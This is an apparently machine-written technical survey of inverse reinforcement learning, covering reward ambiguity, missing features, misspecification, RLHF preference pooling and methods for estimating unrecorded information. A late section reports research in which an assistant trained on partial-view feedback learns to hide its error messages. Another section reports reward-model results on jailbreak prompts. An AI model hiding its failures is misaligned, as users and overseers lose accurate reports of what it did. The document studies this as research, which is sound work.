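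One objection is that the argument would apply equally to physics, where few people conclude that simplicity is useless. Physicists divide the history of the world into laws and starting conditions, and they too could choose a degenerate division, with an empty start and a "law" that lists everything that happens. The reasonable pair may be complex because people are complex, and could still be the shortest way to generate what they do. This is a good objection to the conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support mainly with informal arguments, but it does not undermine step 3. Under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit of program halves the probability, so even a ten-bit difference would favour one of the two opposite rewards by about a thousand to one, but which one it favours depends on the programming language.

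Another reply is that prediction does not require the split, since the policy alone is enough to predict what the doctors will do. That is true in familiar conditions, but in new ones the observer also needs to know what the doctors believe, and *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) argues that behaviour only partly determines an agent's beliefs about the world. Armstrong accepts that prediction is a separate matter. In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, he says that the purpose of assigning preferences to people is to satisfy those preferences.

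### Assumptions that break the tie

Most constructive responses add an assumption about the agent and test how much ambiguity it removes. Shah and colleagues first assumed that people plan in the same way in similar situations. This still allowed the reversed reward, so they added either that people are close to optimal or that the observer knows what people wanted in some of the tasks. They then trained a neural network to imitate the planner. Learning the planner worked better than assuming the wrong bias, but this gain was much smaller than the loss from the network's inaccuracy, even when some rewards were known.

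Schwarzer and colleagues use tasks with known rewards to train a network to predict rewards directly from behaviour, without a planner. With enough data, the method makes the best possible guess, and it came close to the highest achievable performance on Shah and colleagues' benchmark. The new behaviour must come from the same distribution as the training examples. For the doctors, this would mean finding cases where everyone agrees on the goal, and where the doctors know as much as they do in the cases under study and make the same kinds of mistakes.

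*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) relies on a weaker assumption. The observer specifies how far each demonstrator may fall short of optimal and keeps every reward consistent with those limits. A tight limit excludes the reversed reward, under which the doctors would be doing terribly, but no limit can exclude the zero reward, because every choice is optimal under it. Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2021) state explicitly in *Inverse Decision Modeling* that the analyst imposes the standard of good behaviour and uses the data to learn how the agent departs from it.

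Armstrong and Mindermann call such additions *normative assumptions*. They argue that people already share some of these assumptions, because people often agree about one another's motives. They also suggest looking inside the agent. In their example, Alice has a very strong poker hand and calls a bet. She may want the money and think she will win, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and think, from his confidence, that he has the better cards. She would call in either case, but if Alice were a program, its code might show whether it calls when the estimated chance of winning is above one half or below it. Even then, a reader of the code would have to trust that a variable labelled as the chance of winning represents that chance, and a human brain has no labels.

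## How missing features distort the inferred reward

A learner that matches the expert's feature counts earns as much as the expert, provided the reward depends only on features that the observer recorded. Rawat and Rust remark that recorded features always leave out something the expert cared about, so in practice the guarantee is incomplete. To see what one missing feature does, add it to the reward:

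$$r(s,a) = \theta\cdot\phi(s,a) + \eta\,\psi(s,a).$$

Here $\psi$ is the hidden feature and $\eta$ its weight. Let $\nu(\pi)$ be the average discounted total of $\psi$ under a policy $\pi$, and $\nu_E$ the same total for the expert. The learner then falls short of the expert by

$$\theta\cdot\bigl(\mu_E-\mu(\pi)\bigr) + \eta\,\bigl(\nu_E-\nu(\pi)\bigr).$$

Matching the recorded counts to within $\epsilon$ keeps the first term below $\epsilon$, as before, but doesn't limit the second term, which doesn't contain those counts. The only general limit on the second term is Abbeel and Ng's bound, which is proportional to the largest value of the hidden part of the reward. If $\eta\,\psi$ lies between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.9$, the shortfall can be as large as 10. Recording more paths doesn't help, because more paths improve only the estimate of $\mu_E$.

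In the blood-pressure case, suppose the reward is 1 for the right treatment and 0 for the wrong one. This reward is the sum of a recorded term, which is 1 for B and 0 for A, and a hidden term, which applies only to patients with low pressure and is $+1$ for A and $-1$ for B.

| Policy | Recorded term | Hidden term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The doctors | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1 |
| A for a random quarter of patients | 0.75 | −0.125 | 0.625 |
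| B for everyone | 1 | −0.25 | 0.75 |

The random policy, which matches the doctors' counts, does worse than giving everyone B, which doesn't.

The maximum-entropy reward favours B by $\log 3 \approx 1.10$, so a machine that maximises it gives everyone B. This does better here than imitating the doctors, but the result depends on the stakes. Suppose the right treatment is worth 10 to a patient with low pressure and still 1 to anyone else. The doctors would treat every patient as before, so the record and the inferred reward would stay the same. Yet giving everyone A would now score 2.5, against 0.75 for giving everyone B. The inferred reward would still wrongly favour B, because the record shows how often A was right but not how much patients gained from it.

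### When teacher and learner see different features

Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018), in *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, put a number on the damage that such a mismatch can do. Their learner sees $M\phi(s)$ instead of the true features $\phi(s)$, where $M$ is a matrix that may drop some features or blend several into one. With the true weights $\theta^*$ scaled to length 1, they define the *teaching risk* as

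$$\rho = \max_{Mv = 0,\ \|v\|\le 1}\ \theta^*\cdot v.$$

If $Mv = 0$, the learner cannot detect a change $v$ in feature counts, and $\rho$ is the most reward that such a change of length 1 can bring. The value of $\rho$ is 0 if the reward depends only on what the learner observes, and 1 if the reward depends only on what the learner doesn't observe. In the blood-pressure case with equal stakes, the recorded and hidden terms have equal weight, so $\rho = 1/\sqrt2 \approx 0.71$.

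If the learner matches the teacher's counts to within $\epsilon$ in the features it can see, Haug and colleagues prove that the difference in true reward is less than

$$\frac{\epsilon}{\sigma(M)} + \rho D.$$

$D$ is the greatest distance between the feature expectations of any two policies, and $\sigma(M)$ is the smallest factor by which $M$ scales a change entirely within the directions the learner can observe. Better matching reduces the first term but not the second.

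In one example, five cells in a row have rewards proportional to $-1$, $-0.5$, 0, 0.5 and 1, and the learner can see only whether the agent is in the middle cell. An optimal teacher moves right and then alternates between the last two cells. A learner that moves left and alternates between the first two visits the middle cell just as often, so it matches the teacher perfectly on that feature but earns the negative of the teacher's total reward. The teacher can limit the loss by demonstrating a worse policy, alternating between the middle cell and the one to its right. The learner may still adopt the mirror image of this policy, but that loses less.

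Haug and colleagues also prove that when $\rho$ is above zero, a policy that is optimal under the true reward looks suboptimal under every reward the learner can express. However, the proof assumes that the set of achievable feature expectations has a smooth boundary. In a finite problem the set has corners, and an expert at a corner can look optimal to the learner even though a feature is missing.

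Their remedy is for the teacher to give the learner new features, each time choosing the one that lowers $\rho$ the most. This works for a teacher who knows the true weights. An observer doing IRL can't calculate $\rho$ because it depends on those weights, which the observer is still trying to find.

### Weights that shrink

A hidden feature distorts the inferred reward least when it is unrelated to the recorded features, but it can still shrink their inferred weights. Suppose an agent chooses the first of two options with log odds $\theta x + u$, where $x$ is the difference in a recorded feature and $u$ is a hidden term drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. With $\theta = 1$ and $x = 1$, the agent takes the first option 73.1% of the time when $u = 0$. Averaged over all values of $u$, the share falls to 64.8%, because a favourable $u$ can raise the probability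 by at most 26.9 percentage points, while an unfavourable one can lower it by up to 73.1. An observer who doesn't know about $u$ would infer a weight of $\log(0.648/0.352) \approx 0.61$ instead of 1.

A general formula follows from the fact that the softmax curve for two options is close to $\Phi(0.588z)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal curve. Averaging $\Phi$ over a normal hidden term gives another, flatter $\Phi$, so the inferred weight is roughly

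$$\hat\theta \approx \frac{\theta}{\sqrt{1+0.346\,\sigma^2}},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the hidden term. For $\sigma = 2$ this gives 0.65. The exact value depends on $x$, and rises from 0.61 at $x = 1$ to 0.68 at $x = 5$.

Statisticians know this effect well from medical data. According to *Risk prediction in multicentre studies when there is confounding by cluster*, models that leave out a random difference between groups of patients have weights closer to zero than models that include it. *Inconsistent treatment estimates from mis-specified logistic regression analyses of randomized trials* (2014) points out that the bias arises even in randomised trials, where chance assigns the treatment, so nothing hidden can be related to it. A linear model would not have this bias.

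All the weights shrink by about the same factor, which preserves their ratios and the ranking of policies by their recorded features. But the agent looks less rational than it is. With $\sigma = 2$, its temperature seems about one and a half times as high as it is. An observer who treats temperature as a measure of error would then be too ready to overrule the agent.

### Weights that change sign

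A missing feature distorts the inferred reward more when it is correlated with a recorded one. Suppose buyers like quality and dislike paying, but the dataset records only prices. Suppose also that the log odds of choosing the more expensive of two products are the difference in quality minus the difference in price. If quality rises by $k$ for each unit of price, the observer infers a weight on price of $k - 1$ instead of $-1$. With $k = 0.5$, buyers seem half as sensitive to price as they are. With $k = 1.5$, the weight is $+0.5$ and they seem to prefer higher prices.

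This positive weight predicts choices correctly as long as quality rises with price. When the more expensive product costs 1 more, 62% of buyers choose it, as the observer expects. If the seller then raises that product's price by another 1 without changing its quality, the observer predicts that its share will rise to 73%, but it falls to 38%.

The economists Steven Berry, James Levinsohn and Ariel Pakes dealt with this problem in a well-known 1995 study of the American car market. Their model gives each car a quality that buyers can see and the economist can't, and allows it to be related to the price. To separate the two, they used *instruments*, variables that affect the price but are unrelated to the hidden quality. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) applies the same idea to imitation, using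 earlier parts of each path as instruments to correct for noise that neither the expert nor the imitator can see.

Without an instrument, it can be hard to tell even whether a weight is too high or too low. *Semiparametric Dynamic Logit Model with Endogenous Networks* (2026) discusses an estimate of how strongly drinking predicts smoking. The weight is about 0.80 in simple models and 1.50, 3.25 or 1.70 in models that allow for hidden differences between people. A taste for risk might encourage both habits, which would push the simple estimate up, but averaging over such differences pushes it down. We therefore can't conclude from the larger figures that the better models have removed the bias.

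### When copying the expert still works

Some hidden features, such as the ticket inspector's small private shocks, do an imitator almost no harm. In *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022) work out exactly when a hidden feature does matter, given a *causal diagram*, whose arrows show which variables directly affect which.

Their example is a driver filmed by a drone. The drone records the positions and speeds of the cars but not the tail light of the car in front. In a simplified version, the traffic and the tail light each have two possible values, all four combinations are equally likely, and the driver should accelerate exactly when the values agree. The driver always gets this right. In the drone's record, the driver accelerates half the time for either value of the traffic, and an imitator that copies this scores 0.5, while the driver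 scores 1.

Zhang and colleagues look for a set $Z$ of recorded variables that meets the *$\pi$-backdoor criterion*: the action and the reward must be independent given $Z$ in the causal diagram with the arrows out of the action removed. This means that once $Z$ is known, nothing that still influences the expert's choice may also affect the reward other than through the action. If such a set exists, copying how often the expert takes each action for each value of $Z$ earns the expert's average reward. If none exists, the diagram alone cannot guarantee matching that reward, although the particular numbers in the recorded data sometimes make it possible. The tail light and blood pressure examples fail the criterion because the missing variable affects both the expert's choice and whether that choice is right.

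Inferring a reward doesn't solve the problem of missing features. *Causal Imitation Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ruan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which the right action depends on a car horn that the driver hears but the drone recording the traffic does not. The driver always chooses correctly, so the average reward is 1 for every recorded combination of traffic and action. A constant reward therefore fits the data but gives the learner no reason to prefer one action to another, and the learner again scores 0.5.

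Ruan and colleagues show that if a suitable set of variables exists and the observer removes the unnecessary ones, standard IRL algorithms will work on the rest. The learner then does at least as well as the expert, and can do better if the observer also knows something about the form of the reward. In one of their examples without hidden causes, the expert acts at random and scores 0.5, while the learner finds the best policy and scores 1.

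Removing variables can help when a recorded feature does harm. Milli and colleagues' advice to give a robot too many features rather than too few came from simulations in which the extra features were merely irrelevant. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (Tagor, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) describes a harmful one. A simulated four-legged robot crosses a maze in an unrecorded wind. The expert knows which way its body is facing, but the imitator has only a compass, which the wind disturbs. The compass reading correlates with the expert's turns during training, so the imitator learns to rely on it and then walks into walls when the wind changes.

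In these mazes, methods that used every recorded variable almost never reached the goal. The new methods of Tagor and colleagues, which leave out misleading variables such as the compass, averaged 90% of the expert's success rate across all tasks, even though the hidden body orientation breaks the strict condition for imitation. This suggests that a partial correction can help a lot. However, the experimenters knew the causal diagram because they had built the mazes. Ruan, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge in *Causal Imitation for Markov Decision Processes* that this knowledge may not be available in practice; in the doctors' case, someone would first have to suspect that blood pressure mattered.

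### How much a wrong model matters

A missing feature is one of many ways the observer's model of behaviour can be wrong. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask which errors the standard models tolerate. Their stricter test is whether the inferred reward ranks all policies correctly. By this test, maximum causal entropy tolerates only a wrong weight on entropy, and Ramachandran and Amir's model of mistakes tolerates only a wrong temperature.

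The looser test is whether the inferred reward has the right optimal policies. Schwarzer and colleagues cite the condition that the mistake model needs to pass it, which is that the agent takes the best actions most often. The doctors don't meet this condition when the stakes are high for patients with low pressure, because A is then the better treatment to give everyone but the rarer one in the record. Maximum causal entropy has no simple guarantee like this, because its agent may prefer a worse action that leads to more choice. For example, the agent will more often than not pass up a reward of 1.2 to choose between options worth 1 and 0, because that choice has a soft value of 1.313.

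A second study, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024), measures the error on a scale from 0, where two rewards rank all policies alike, to 1, where they rank them in opposite orders. It proves that even a tiny mistake in the observer's assumed discount factor or transition probabilities can produce an error of about 0.5 or more.

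The two rooms and two buttons show how this can happen. The agent's log odds of pressing red were $b + 0.9d = 1.10$, where $b$ is the extra reward for red and $d$ the extra reward for being in room B. Suppose the observer wrongly assumes a discount factor of 0.89. A reward of $b = 179.1$ and $d = -200$ then fits the record, since $179.1 - 178 = 1.1$. With the true discount factor, the same reward gives log odds of $179.1 - 180 = -0.9$, so the agent would be more likely to press blue.

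This reward is implausibly large for an agent that presses red only three times as often as blue, and it depends on two huge numbers that almost cancel. An observer who preferred small rewards would never choose it. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the set of possible rewards might avoid some of their negative results, as long as the set still includes the true reward.

They also prove that in any model where choices vary smoothly with the reward, including maximum causal entropy, an arbitrarily small change in the agent's policy can lead to a large error in the inferred reward. As a rough illustration, if a hidden feature lowers one option's share of choices from 50.1% to 49.9%, the inferred preference reverses. Their measure of error ignores the size of the reward, so it treats this as a complete reversal even if very little is at stake.

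The theorems show that no general guarantee exists, but they don't show that typical errors are large. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong models of human behaviour led to large errors in the inferred reward, but the errors became smaller as the models improved.

### Pooling the preferences of many people

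Developers train chatbots partly by *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a program fits a reward to their choices using the softmax rule for two options, and the chatbot learns to produce answers with a high reward. The program's data usually don't include who made each comparison or why. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a comparison but is missing from the data.

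They imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users find the information a slight nuisance, worth $-0.1$, and the other 20% gain 1 from it. The information is worth $+0.12$ on average, but it loses 80% of comparisons, so the fitted reward for including it is $\log 4 \approx 1.39$ lower than for the alternative, and the chatbot learns to leave it out. The same thing happens in the doctors' case with unequal stakes.

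Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when there are more than two options, the fitted reward ranks them by *Borda count*, a voting rule that scores each option by its average share of wins against the others. This ranking can differ from both majority rule and the ranking by average value. Suppose 51% of people rank three answers $a$, $b$, $c$ and the other 49% rank them $b$, $c$, $a$. A majority prefers $a$ to each of the others, and if its supporters like it enough, $a$ also has the highest average value. But $a$ wins only 51% of its comparisons, while $b$ wins 49% of those against $a$ and all of those against $c$, for an average of 74.5%, so the fitted reward ranks $b$ first.

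The theorem assumes that the program draws pairs evenly and that the reward can take any value for any answer. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) adds that real systems have limited comparisons and a restricted reward function, so they follow the Borda rule only approximately.

Siththaranjan and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, the fitted reward ranks answers by their average value if the hidden context acts as independent noise with the same distribution for every answer. In this harmless case, weights shrink but keep their order. In general, though, no algorithm can always recover that ranking from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data, because comparisons don't reveal how much each person cares.

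One proposed improvement is to learn a distribution of scores for each answer instead of a single score. It was tested on a public dataset in which half the comparisons reward helpful answers and half reward harmless ones, but the program's data did not include which was which. In one version of the method, the answer itself explained 89% of the variation in scores on the helpful half and 77% on the harmless half, but only 53% when the halves were combined, a drop that correctly indicates a missing variable.

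The missing variable also had practical consequences. The researchers tested the fitted rewards on *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. An ordinary reward fitted to the combined data preferred the harmful answer to the safe one for 25.1% of these prompts. With a distribution of scores for each answer, the program could use the low end of the range, which penalises answers that score badly under one group of comparisons. This cut the rate to 13.4%, while accuracy in judging helpfulness fell only slightly, from 68.2% to 66.2%.

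### When the judge sees less than the machine

In the cases so far, the person had information the machine lacked. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies the reverse case, in which a person judges a machine's work without seeing all of it. In the paper's example, an assistant installs software and can hide its error messages. A user who sees no message can't tell whether the assistant tried and failed or never tried.

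Suppose a failed installation is worth $-4$ to the user and an untouched computer is worth 0. If an error appears, the user knows that the result is worth $-4$. If nothing appears, and the user thinks it three times as likely that the assistant did nothing as that the installation failed, the user's expected value is $-1$. With a temperature of 1, the user then prefers a hidden failure to a visible one 95% of the time, although both are worth $-4$. An assistant trained on these judgements therefore learns to hide its errors.

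Lang and colleagues show that standard RLHF rewards the machine for how good its work looks to the person, given what that person believes. If the resulting policy is not truly optimal, it must have at least one of two faults. One is *deceptive inflation*, where the person overrates the machine's work by more than they would overrate the best policy's. The other is *overjustification*, where the machine gives up some real reward to correct the person's overly low impression of its work, for instance by filling the screen with unnecessary logs. The proof assumes that the state of the world fully determines what the person sees.

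Collecting more judgements of the same kind does not solve the problem. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) splits a bound on the error in the fitted reward into separate terms. More comparisons reduce the statistical term but not the term caused by wrong assumptions about what the judge believes.

If the designers know the person's beliefs exactly, they can correct for them. Lang and colleagues prove that the person's judgements then sometimes determine the value of every path up to a constant, but in other cases leave enough ambiguity for the machine to do arbitrarily badly. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) notes that its guarantee fails when the designers' model doesn't cover the person's actual beliefs. A user who knew the assistant's policy and reasoned perfectly would not be fooled, because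 they would allow for hidden failures when nothing appeared on the screen.

Missing information may also be harder to detect when the judge lacks it than when the observer does. The feature hidden from the observer made the doctors' choices look random, which was a sign that something was missing. But users who share the same mistaken belief about a blank screen will agree with one another almost every time, so their judgements look as consistent as a reliable expert's.

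## Estimating how much information is missing from the record

When a missing feature makes an expert's choices look random, an observer can use that apparent randomness to estimate how much information is missing. Benac and colleagues estimate how much the reward in each episode would have to change for the expert's choices to look optimal. They take a large change as a sign that the record lacks much of what the expert knew. A hospital could use the estimate to decide whether to collect more data, or how far to trust conclusions from the data it has.

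They do not try to recover the missing information itself, which would require a model of how the record relates to the truth. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Noisy Observations*, for example, the observer hears a patrolling robot without seeing it, and infers its movements from the loudness because sound fades with distance in a known way. Nobody has such a model for what a doctor notices at the bedside.

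### The smallest change to the reward

Take $N$ episodes, such as hospital stays, each with recorded states $x_{nt}$ and actions $a_{nt}$. Benac and colleagues give each episode a list of numbers $z_n$, which stays the same throughout the episode and stands for everything the expert knew and the record omits. The observer then solves

$$\min_{z,\,\theta}\ \sum_n \|z_n\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{n,t} d\bigl(a_{nt},\, \pi^*_{r_\theta}(z_n, x_{nt})\bigr) \le \zeta,$$

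where $d$ is the mismatch between the expert's action and the optimal policy, for instance minus the logarithm of the action's probability, and $\zeta$ is the mismatch that the observer will tolerate. With every $z_n$ at zero, this is conventional IRL, which cannot fit well if the same recorded state led to different actions. At the other extreme, $z_n$ could simply list the expert's actions and fit any record perfectly. Minimising the size of $z_n$ discourages this.

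But the size of $z_n$ is arbitrary until the observer restricts how it enters the reward. Suppose the reward for action $a$ is $\phi_a z_n + \psi_a x$. Multiplying every $\phi_a$ by 1,000 and dividing every $z_n$ by 1,000 leaves the reward and the choices unchanged, yet the supposed amount of missing information falls by a factor of 1,000.

Benac and colleagues therefore use localised changes of a fixed shape, which they call perturbations:

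$$r(z_n,x,a) = \bar r_\theta(x,a) + \sum_{k=1}^{K} \exp\left(-\frac{\|x-\mu_k\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right) z_{n,k,a}.$$

The shared reward $\bar r_\theta$ is a neural network that is the same in every episode. The points $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_K$ lie among the recorded states, and the exponential equals 1 at each point and decreases with distance from it. The coefficient $z_{n,k,a}$ is therefore the extra reward for action $a$ near point $k$ in episode $n$. The size of $z_n$ is the sum of the absolute values of its coefficients. It counts once per episode, so a coefficient adds the same amount whether it explains ten similar decisions or one.

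In the blood-pressure case, suppose each episode is one decision, the shared reward reproduces the 25% and 75% shares, and the observer wants to give each patient's actual treatment a probability of 95%. At a temperature of 1, the reward must change by $\log 19 + \log 3 \approx 4.04$ for a patient who received A and by $\log 19 - \log 3 \approx 1.85$ for a patient who received B, or 2.40 on average. At a temperature of 0.3, which Benac and colleagues use throughout, the average is 0.72. The size of the change is therefore an amount of reward, not a count of missing facts, and can be compared only at the same temperature.

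### Fitting in two phases

The algorithm solves a version of this problem with penalties in place of the strict limit on mismatch:

1. Set every $z_n$ to zero and fit the shared reward by maximum causal entropy. Benac and colleagues have no transition probabilities, so they penalise violations of the soft Bellman equations on the recorded transitions.
2. Freeze the shared reward. Fit the perturbations, the points $\mu_k$ and the action values together, with a penalty on the size of each $z_n$. A further penalty keeps the action values at $z_n = 0$ close to those from the first phase, so that they cannot improve the fit on their own by copying the expert.

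Without the freeze, the perturbations could absorb behaviour that the recorded features explain. But because the shared reward is fitted first, it already contains the distortions that missing features cause, so the perturbations measure only what is left over.

### Navigation, cancer and intensive care

Benac and colleagues tested the method on three navigation tasks, a cancer simulator and hospital records. In the table, accuracy is the percentage of the expert's actions that the model matches. For the navigation tasks, it counts only actions taken in places where the hidden information matters.

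| Setting | Accuracy, shared reward only | Accuracy with perturbations | Average size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation: one hidden bit, one decision | 67.9 | 99.6 | 1.2 |
| Navigation: one hidden bit, two decisions | 59.6 | 98.4 | 1.1 |
| Navigation: two hidden bits, two decisions | 59.4 | 97.1 | 2.7 |
| Cancer: one weak predictor hidden | 93.7 | 97.7 | 0.54 |
| Cancer: two tissue measurements and time recorded | 91.7 | 97.2 | 0.91 |
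| Cancer: only time recorded | 87.9 | 96.3 | 1.65 |
| Intensive care: all recorded features | 63.2 | 89.4 | 5.63 |
| Intensive care: time and weak predictors | 55.2 | 90.7 | 13.56 |
| Intensive care: only time | 54.8 | 90.2 | 13.66 |

In the simplest navigation task, an agent moves up from the bottom of a square to its centre, then turns left or right according to a hidden bit, a single yes-or-no fact. The observer records only positions. Conventional IRL matched only 67.9% of actions in the centre, compared with 99.9% elsewhere. The perturbations appeared mainly near the centre and favoured the correct turn. They fell into two groups, one for each value of the bit, and into four groups when there were two independent bits.

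The sizes in these tasks increase with the number of hidden bits, but the method does not guarantee this. A bit that matters in two distant places may need a separate coefficient for each. In the task with one bit and two decisions, the agent turns the same way both times, so one broad perturbation in favour of left or right might cover both places. If the bit had meant turning left and then right, the size would probably have been larger, even though the same amount of information would have been missing.

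The cancer simulator follows a brain tumour through 30 monthly decisions about whether to give chemotherapy. The perturbations tripled in size as Benac and colleagues hid more features from the observer. When time was the only recorded feature, conventional IRL did worst around months 3, 9 and 22, and the largest perturbations appeared near those months. Their timing could be the most useful output for a hospital, since it indicates where to look for the missing feature.

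The real records came from 1,684 intensive-care stays of patients with low blood pressure. Each hour, doctors could give fluids, a drug that raises blood pressure, both or neither. With time as the only feature, the measured size was 13.66. Adding features that barely predict treatment left it almost unchanged at 13.56, while adding all 14 clinical variables cut it to 5.63. So the measure responds to how relevant the recorded features are, not just how many there are. The remaining 5.63 could reflect bedside observations that nobody recorded, but this test provides no evidence of that.

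### What the accuracy figures measure

Benac and colleagues fit each stay's perturbation to the doctors' actions during that stay, then scored the model on the same actions. The rise from 63.2% to 89.4% in intensive care therefore does not mean that the model can predict nine in ten treatments for a new patient. They describe no held-out data, used one set of demonstrations per experiment, and report no error bars.

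The perturbations are also very flexible. Each stay has 120 coefficients (30 points times four possible actions) but only about 59 transitions on average, from a dataset of about 100,000. The penalty limits this flexibility by pushing many coefficients towards zero, but good accuracy on the same actions is still weak evidence that the perturbations represent anything real. Benac and colleagues note that earlier models reached only 50–60% on this task, but those models did not have a separate set of coefficients for every stay.

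A better test would be to fit the perturbation to the early part of each stay and use it to predict the later treatments. The predictions should improve if the perturbation represents a lasting fact about the patient, but not if it only fits chance variation in the early treatments.

### Errors and habits

Benac and colleagues assume that the doctors chose nearly optimally, but the size of the perturbations cannot confirm this. If a quarter of the treatments in the one-decision example had been mistakes, the average size would still be 0.72.

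Longer episodes make it somewhat easier to tell missing information from random error. If a lasting condition leads a doctor to choose A in ten similar states, one coefficient explains all ten choices. If the doctor chooses A three times and B seven times at random in the same recorded state, no coefficient explains both choices. The fit must then leave some choices unexplained or, where the recorded times differ, use several narrow perturbations. Scattered errors therefore tend to lower the accuracy or increase the size. But a hidden feature that changes every hour has the same effect, and a doctor's habit of preferring fluids resembles a lasting condition of the patient.

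Benac and colleagues describe no simulation in which the expert makes mistakes, so their results do not show how much missing information the method would estimate for a careless expert with a complete record. They compare their approach to sensitivity analysis in economics and statistics, which calculates how strong a missing variable would have to be to change a conclusion. Read this way, the estimate is how large the unrecorded influences on the doctors' choices must have been if the doctors chose well.

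### Several rewards

The variation might also come from experts who want different things. Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues (2011), in *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions*, assume that each recorded path follows one of $K$ reward functions, without labels to show which. They alternate between two steps, a procedure called *expectation-maximisation*:

1. Given the current rewards, calculate the probability $w_{ij}$ that path $i$ follows reward $j$. This is proportional to $\rho_j\prod_t \pi_{\theta_j}(a_{it}\mid s_{it})$, where $\rho_j$ is the share of paths that follow reward $j$.
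2. Set each $\rho_j$ to the average of $w_{ij}$ over the paths. Then refit each reward by IRL, counting path $i$ with weight $w_{ij}$.

Suppose a doctor is equally likely to be following either of two rewards, and would choose A 90% of the time under the first and 10% of the time under the second. The choices A, A, B have probability $0.9\times0.9\times0.1 = 0.081$ under the first reward and $0.1\times0.1\times0.9 = 0.009$ under the second. Given these choices, the probability that the doctor was following the first reward is therefore 90%.

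Babeş-Vroman and colleagues tested their algorithm on 12 paths through a small grid with puddles, five from an expert who avoided the puddles and seven from one who ignored them. They allowed five clusters, and the algorithm found two distinct policies and three copies. It assigned a path that either expert might have taken partly to both clusters. In a driving simulator with four driving styles, the program imitated a new drive better when it clustered earlier drives than when it learned from the new drive alone or treated all the drives as the work of one expert.

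The observer must usually choose the number of rewards, but *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions* (Choi and Kim, 2012) uses a Dirichlet process, a prior that does not fix the number of clusters in advance. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) notes that the 2011 method relies on discrete states and does not scale to large continuous state spaces, and instead fits a policy directly to each cluster. The *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (2026) allows the reward to change from step to step within a path. This suits an agent with changing goals, but gives the observer more ways to explain an error as a change of goal.

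A mixture of rewards can be the same model as a single reward that depends on a hidden feature. If a hidden feature $z$ keeps one of $K$ values throughout an episode and affects only the reward, then $r(x,1,a),\dots,r(x,K,a)$ are $K$ reward functions. For the doctors, the algorithm could infer that a quarter of episodes follow a reward that favours A, but not whether this is because some doctors prefer A or because some patients need it.

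### Lasting types

Economists add *unobserved types* to their dynamic discrete choice models for a similar reason. For example, *The Career Decisions of Young Men* (Wolpin and Keane, 1995) models schooling, work and choice of occupation using 11 years of survey data. Two men with the same recorded schooling and experience may differ in a talent that the survey did not measure, and that difference will affect their choices year after year, which a model with only fresh private shocks at every decision cannot represent.

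*CCP Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Unobserved Heterogeneity* (Arcidiacono and Miller, 2007) combines lasting types with private shocks and also uses expectation-maximisation. An agent's type can affect both the reward and what happens next, so it could represent blood pressure that influences recovery as well as the choice of treatment. Benac and colleagues' perturbations, by contrast, enter only the reward.

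Arcidiacono and Miller published the method in 2011, in *Conditional Choice Probability Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models With Unobserved Heterogeneity*. It allows the type, which the economist cannot see, to be permanent or to follow a Markov chain. In one of their simulations, students learn their type, meaning how much they enjoy a drug, only by trying it, and the economist does not know it even then. In another, firms decide whether to enter or leave markets while unobserved demand changes over time. The method gave precise estimates on simulated data with little computation.

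These models estimate how common each type is, but not which type each person has. That is enough to predict how a population will respond to a new policy, but a doctor needs to know about the individual patient. The models also don't show what a type represents. It may be a talent, a taste or a persistent mistake, and the economist has to use other evidence to argue for one of these.

### Differences in skill

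Some experts may simply be better than others. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev and Pedarsani, 2025) gives demonstrator $i$ the reward weights $\theta + \epsilon_i$, where $\theta$ is the true reward and $\epsilon_i$ is the demonstrator's bias. Each demonstrator also has a precision $\beta_i$, the inverse of the temperature. The observer must know who produced each path.

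Behaviour depends on these numbers only through the product $\beta_i(\theta+\epsilon_i)$, so setting $\theta$ to zero and giving every demonstrator a separate reward would fit just as well. Beliaev and Pedarsani add a penalty on the biases to discourage this, but they do not guarantee that the method recovers the true reward.

In a simulated grid world, the method's policies did 30.3% better on average than those from ordinary maximum-entropy IRL. In the video game Space Invaders, using combined data from a trained program and human players, the method scored 910, compared with 755 for the same learning algorithm without a model of the demonstrators.

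The grid-world test suited the method because the researchers drew each bias at random around zero, so the biases tended to cancel. A hidden feature that every expert uses would instead shift all their choices in the same direction. If every doctor gives A to the same quarter of patients, their records look alike, and there are no individual differences for the method to explain. Like conventional IRL, it would rate B as better and the doctors as imprecise.

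### Storks with different goals and temperatures

Zhu, Fang and Zheng (2026) combine several rewards with several temperatures in *TRAIL-IRL*, without needing to know who produced each path. Because choices reveal only the ratio of reward to temperature, *TRAIL-IRL* fixes the overall size of each reward. A high temperature may therefore mean only that an agent cares little about the outcome.

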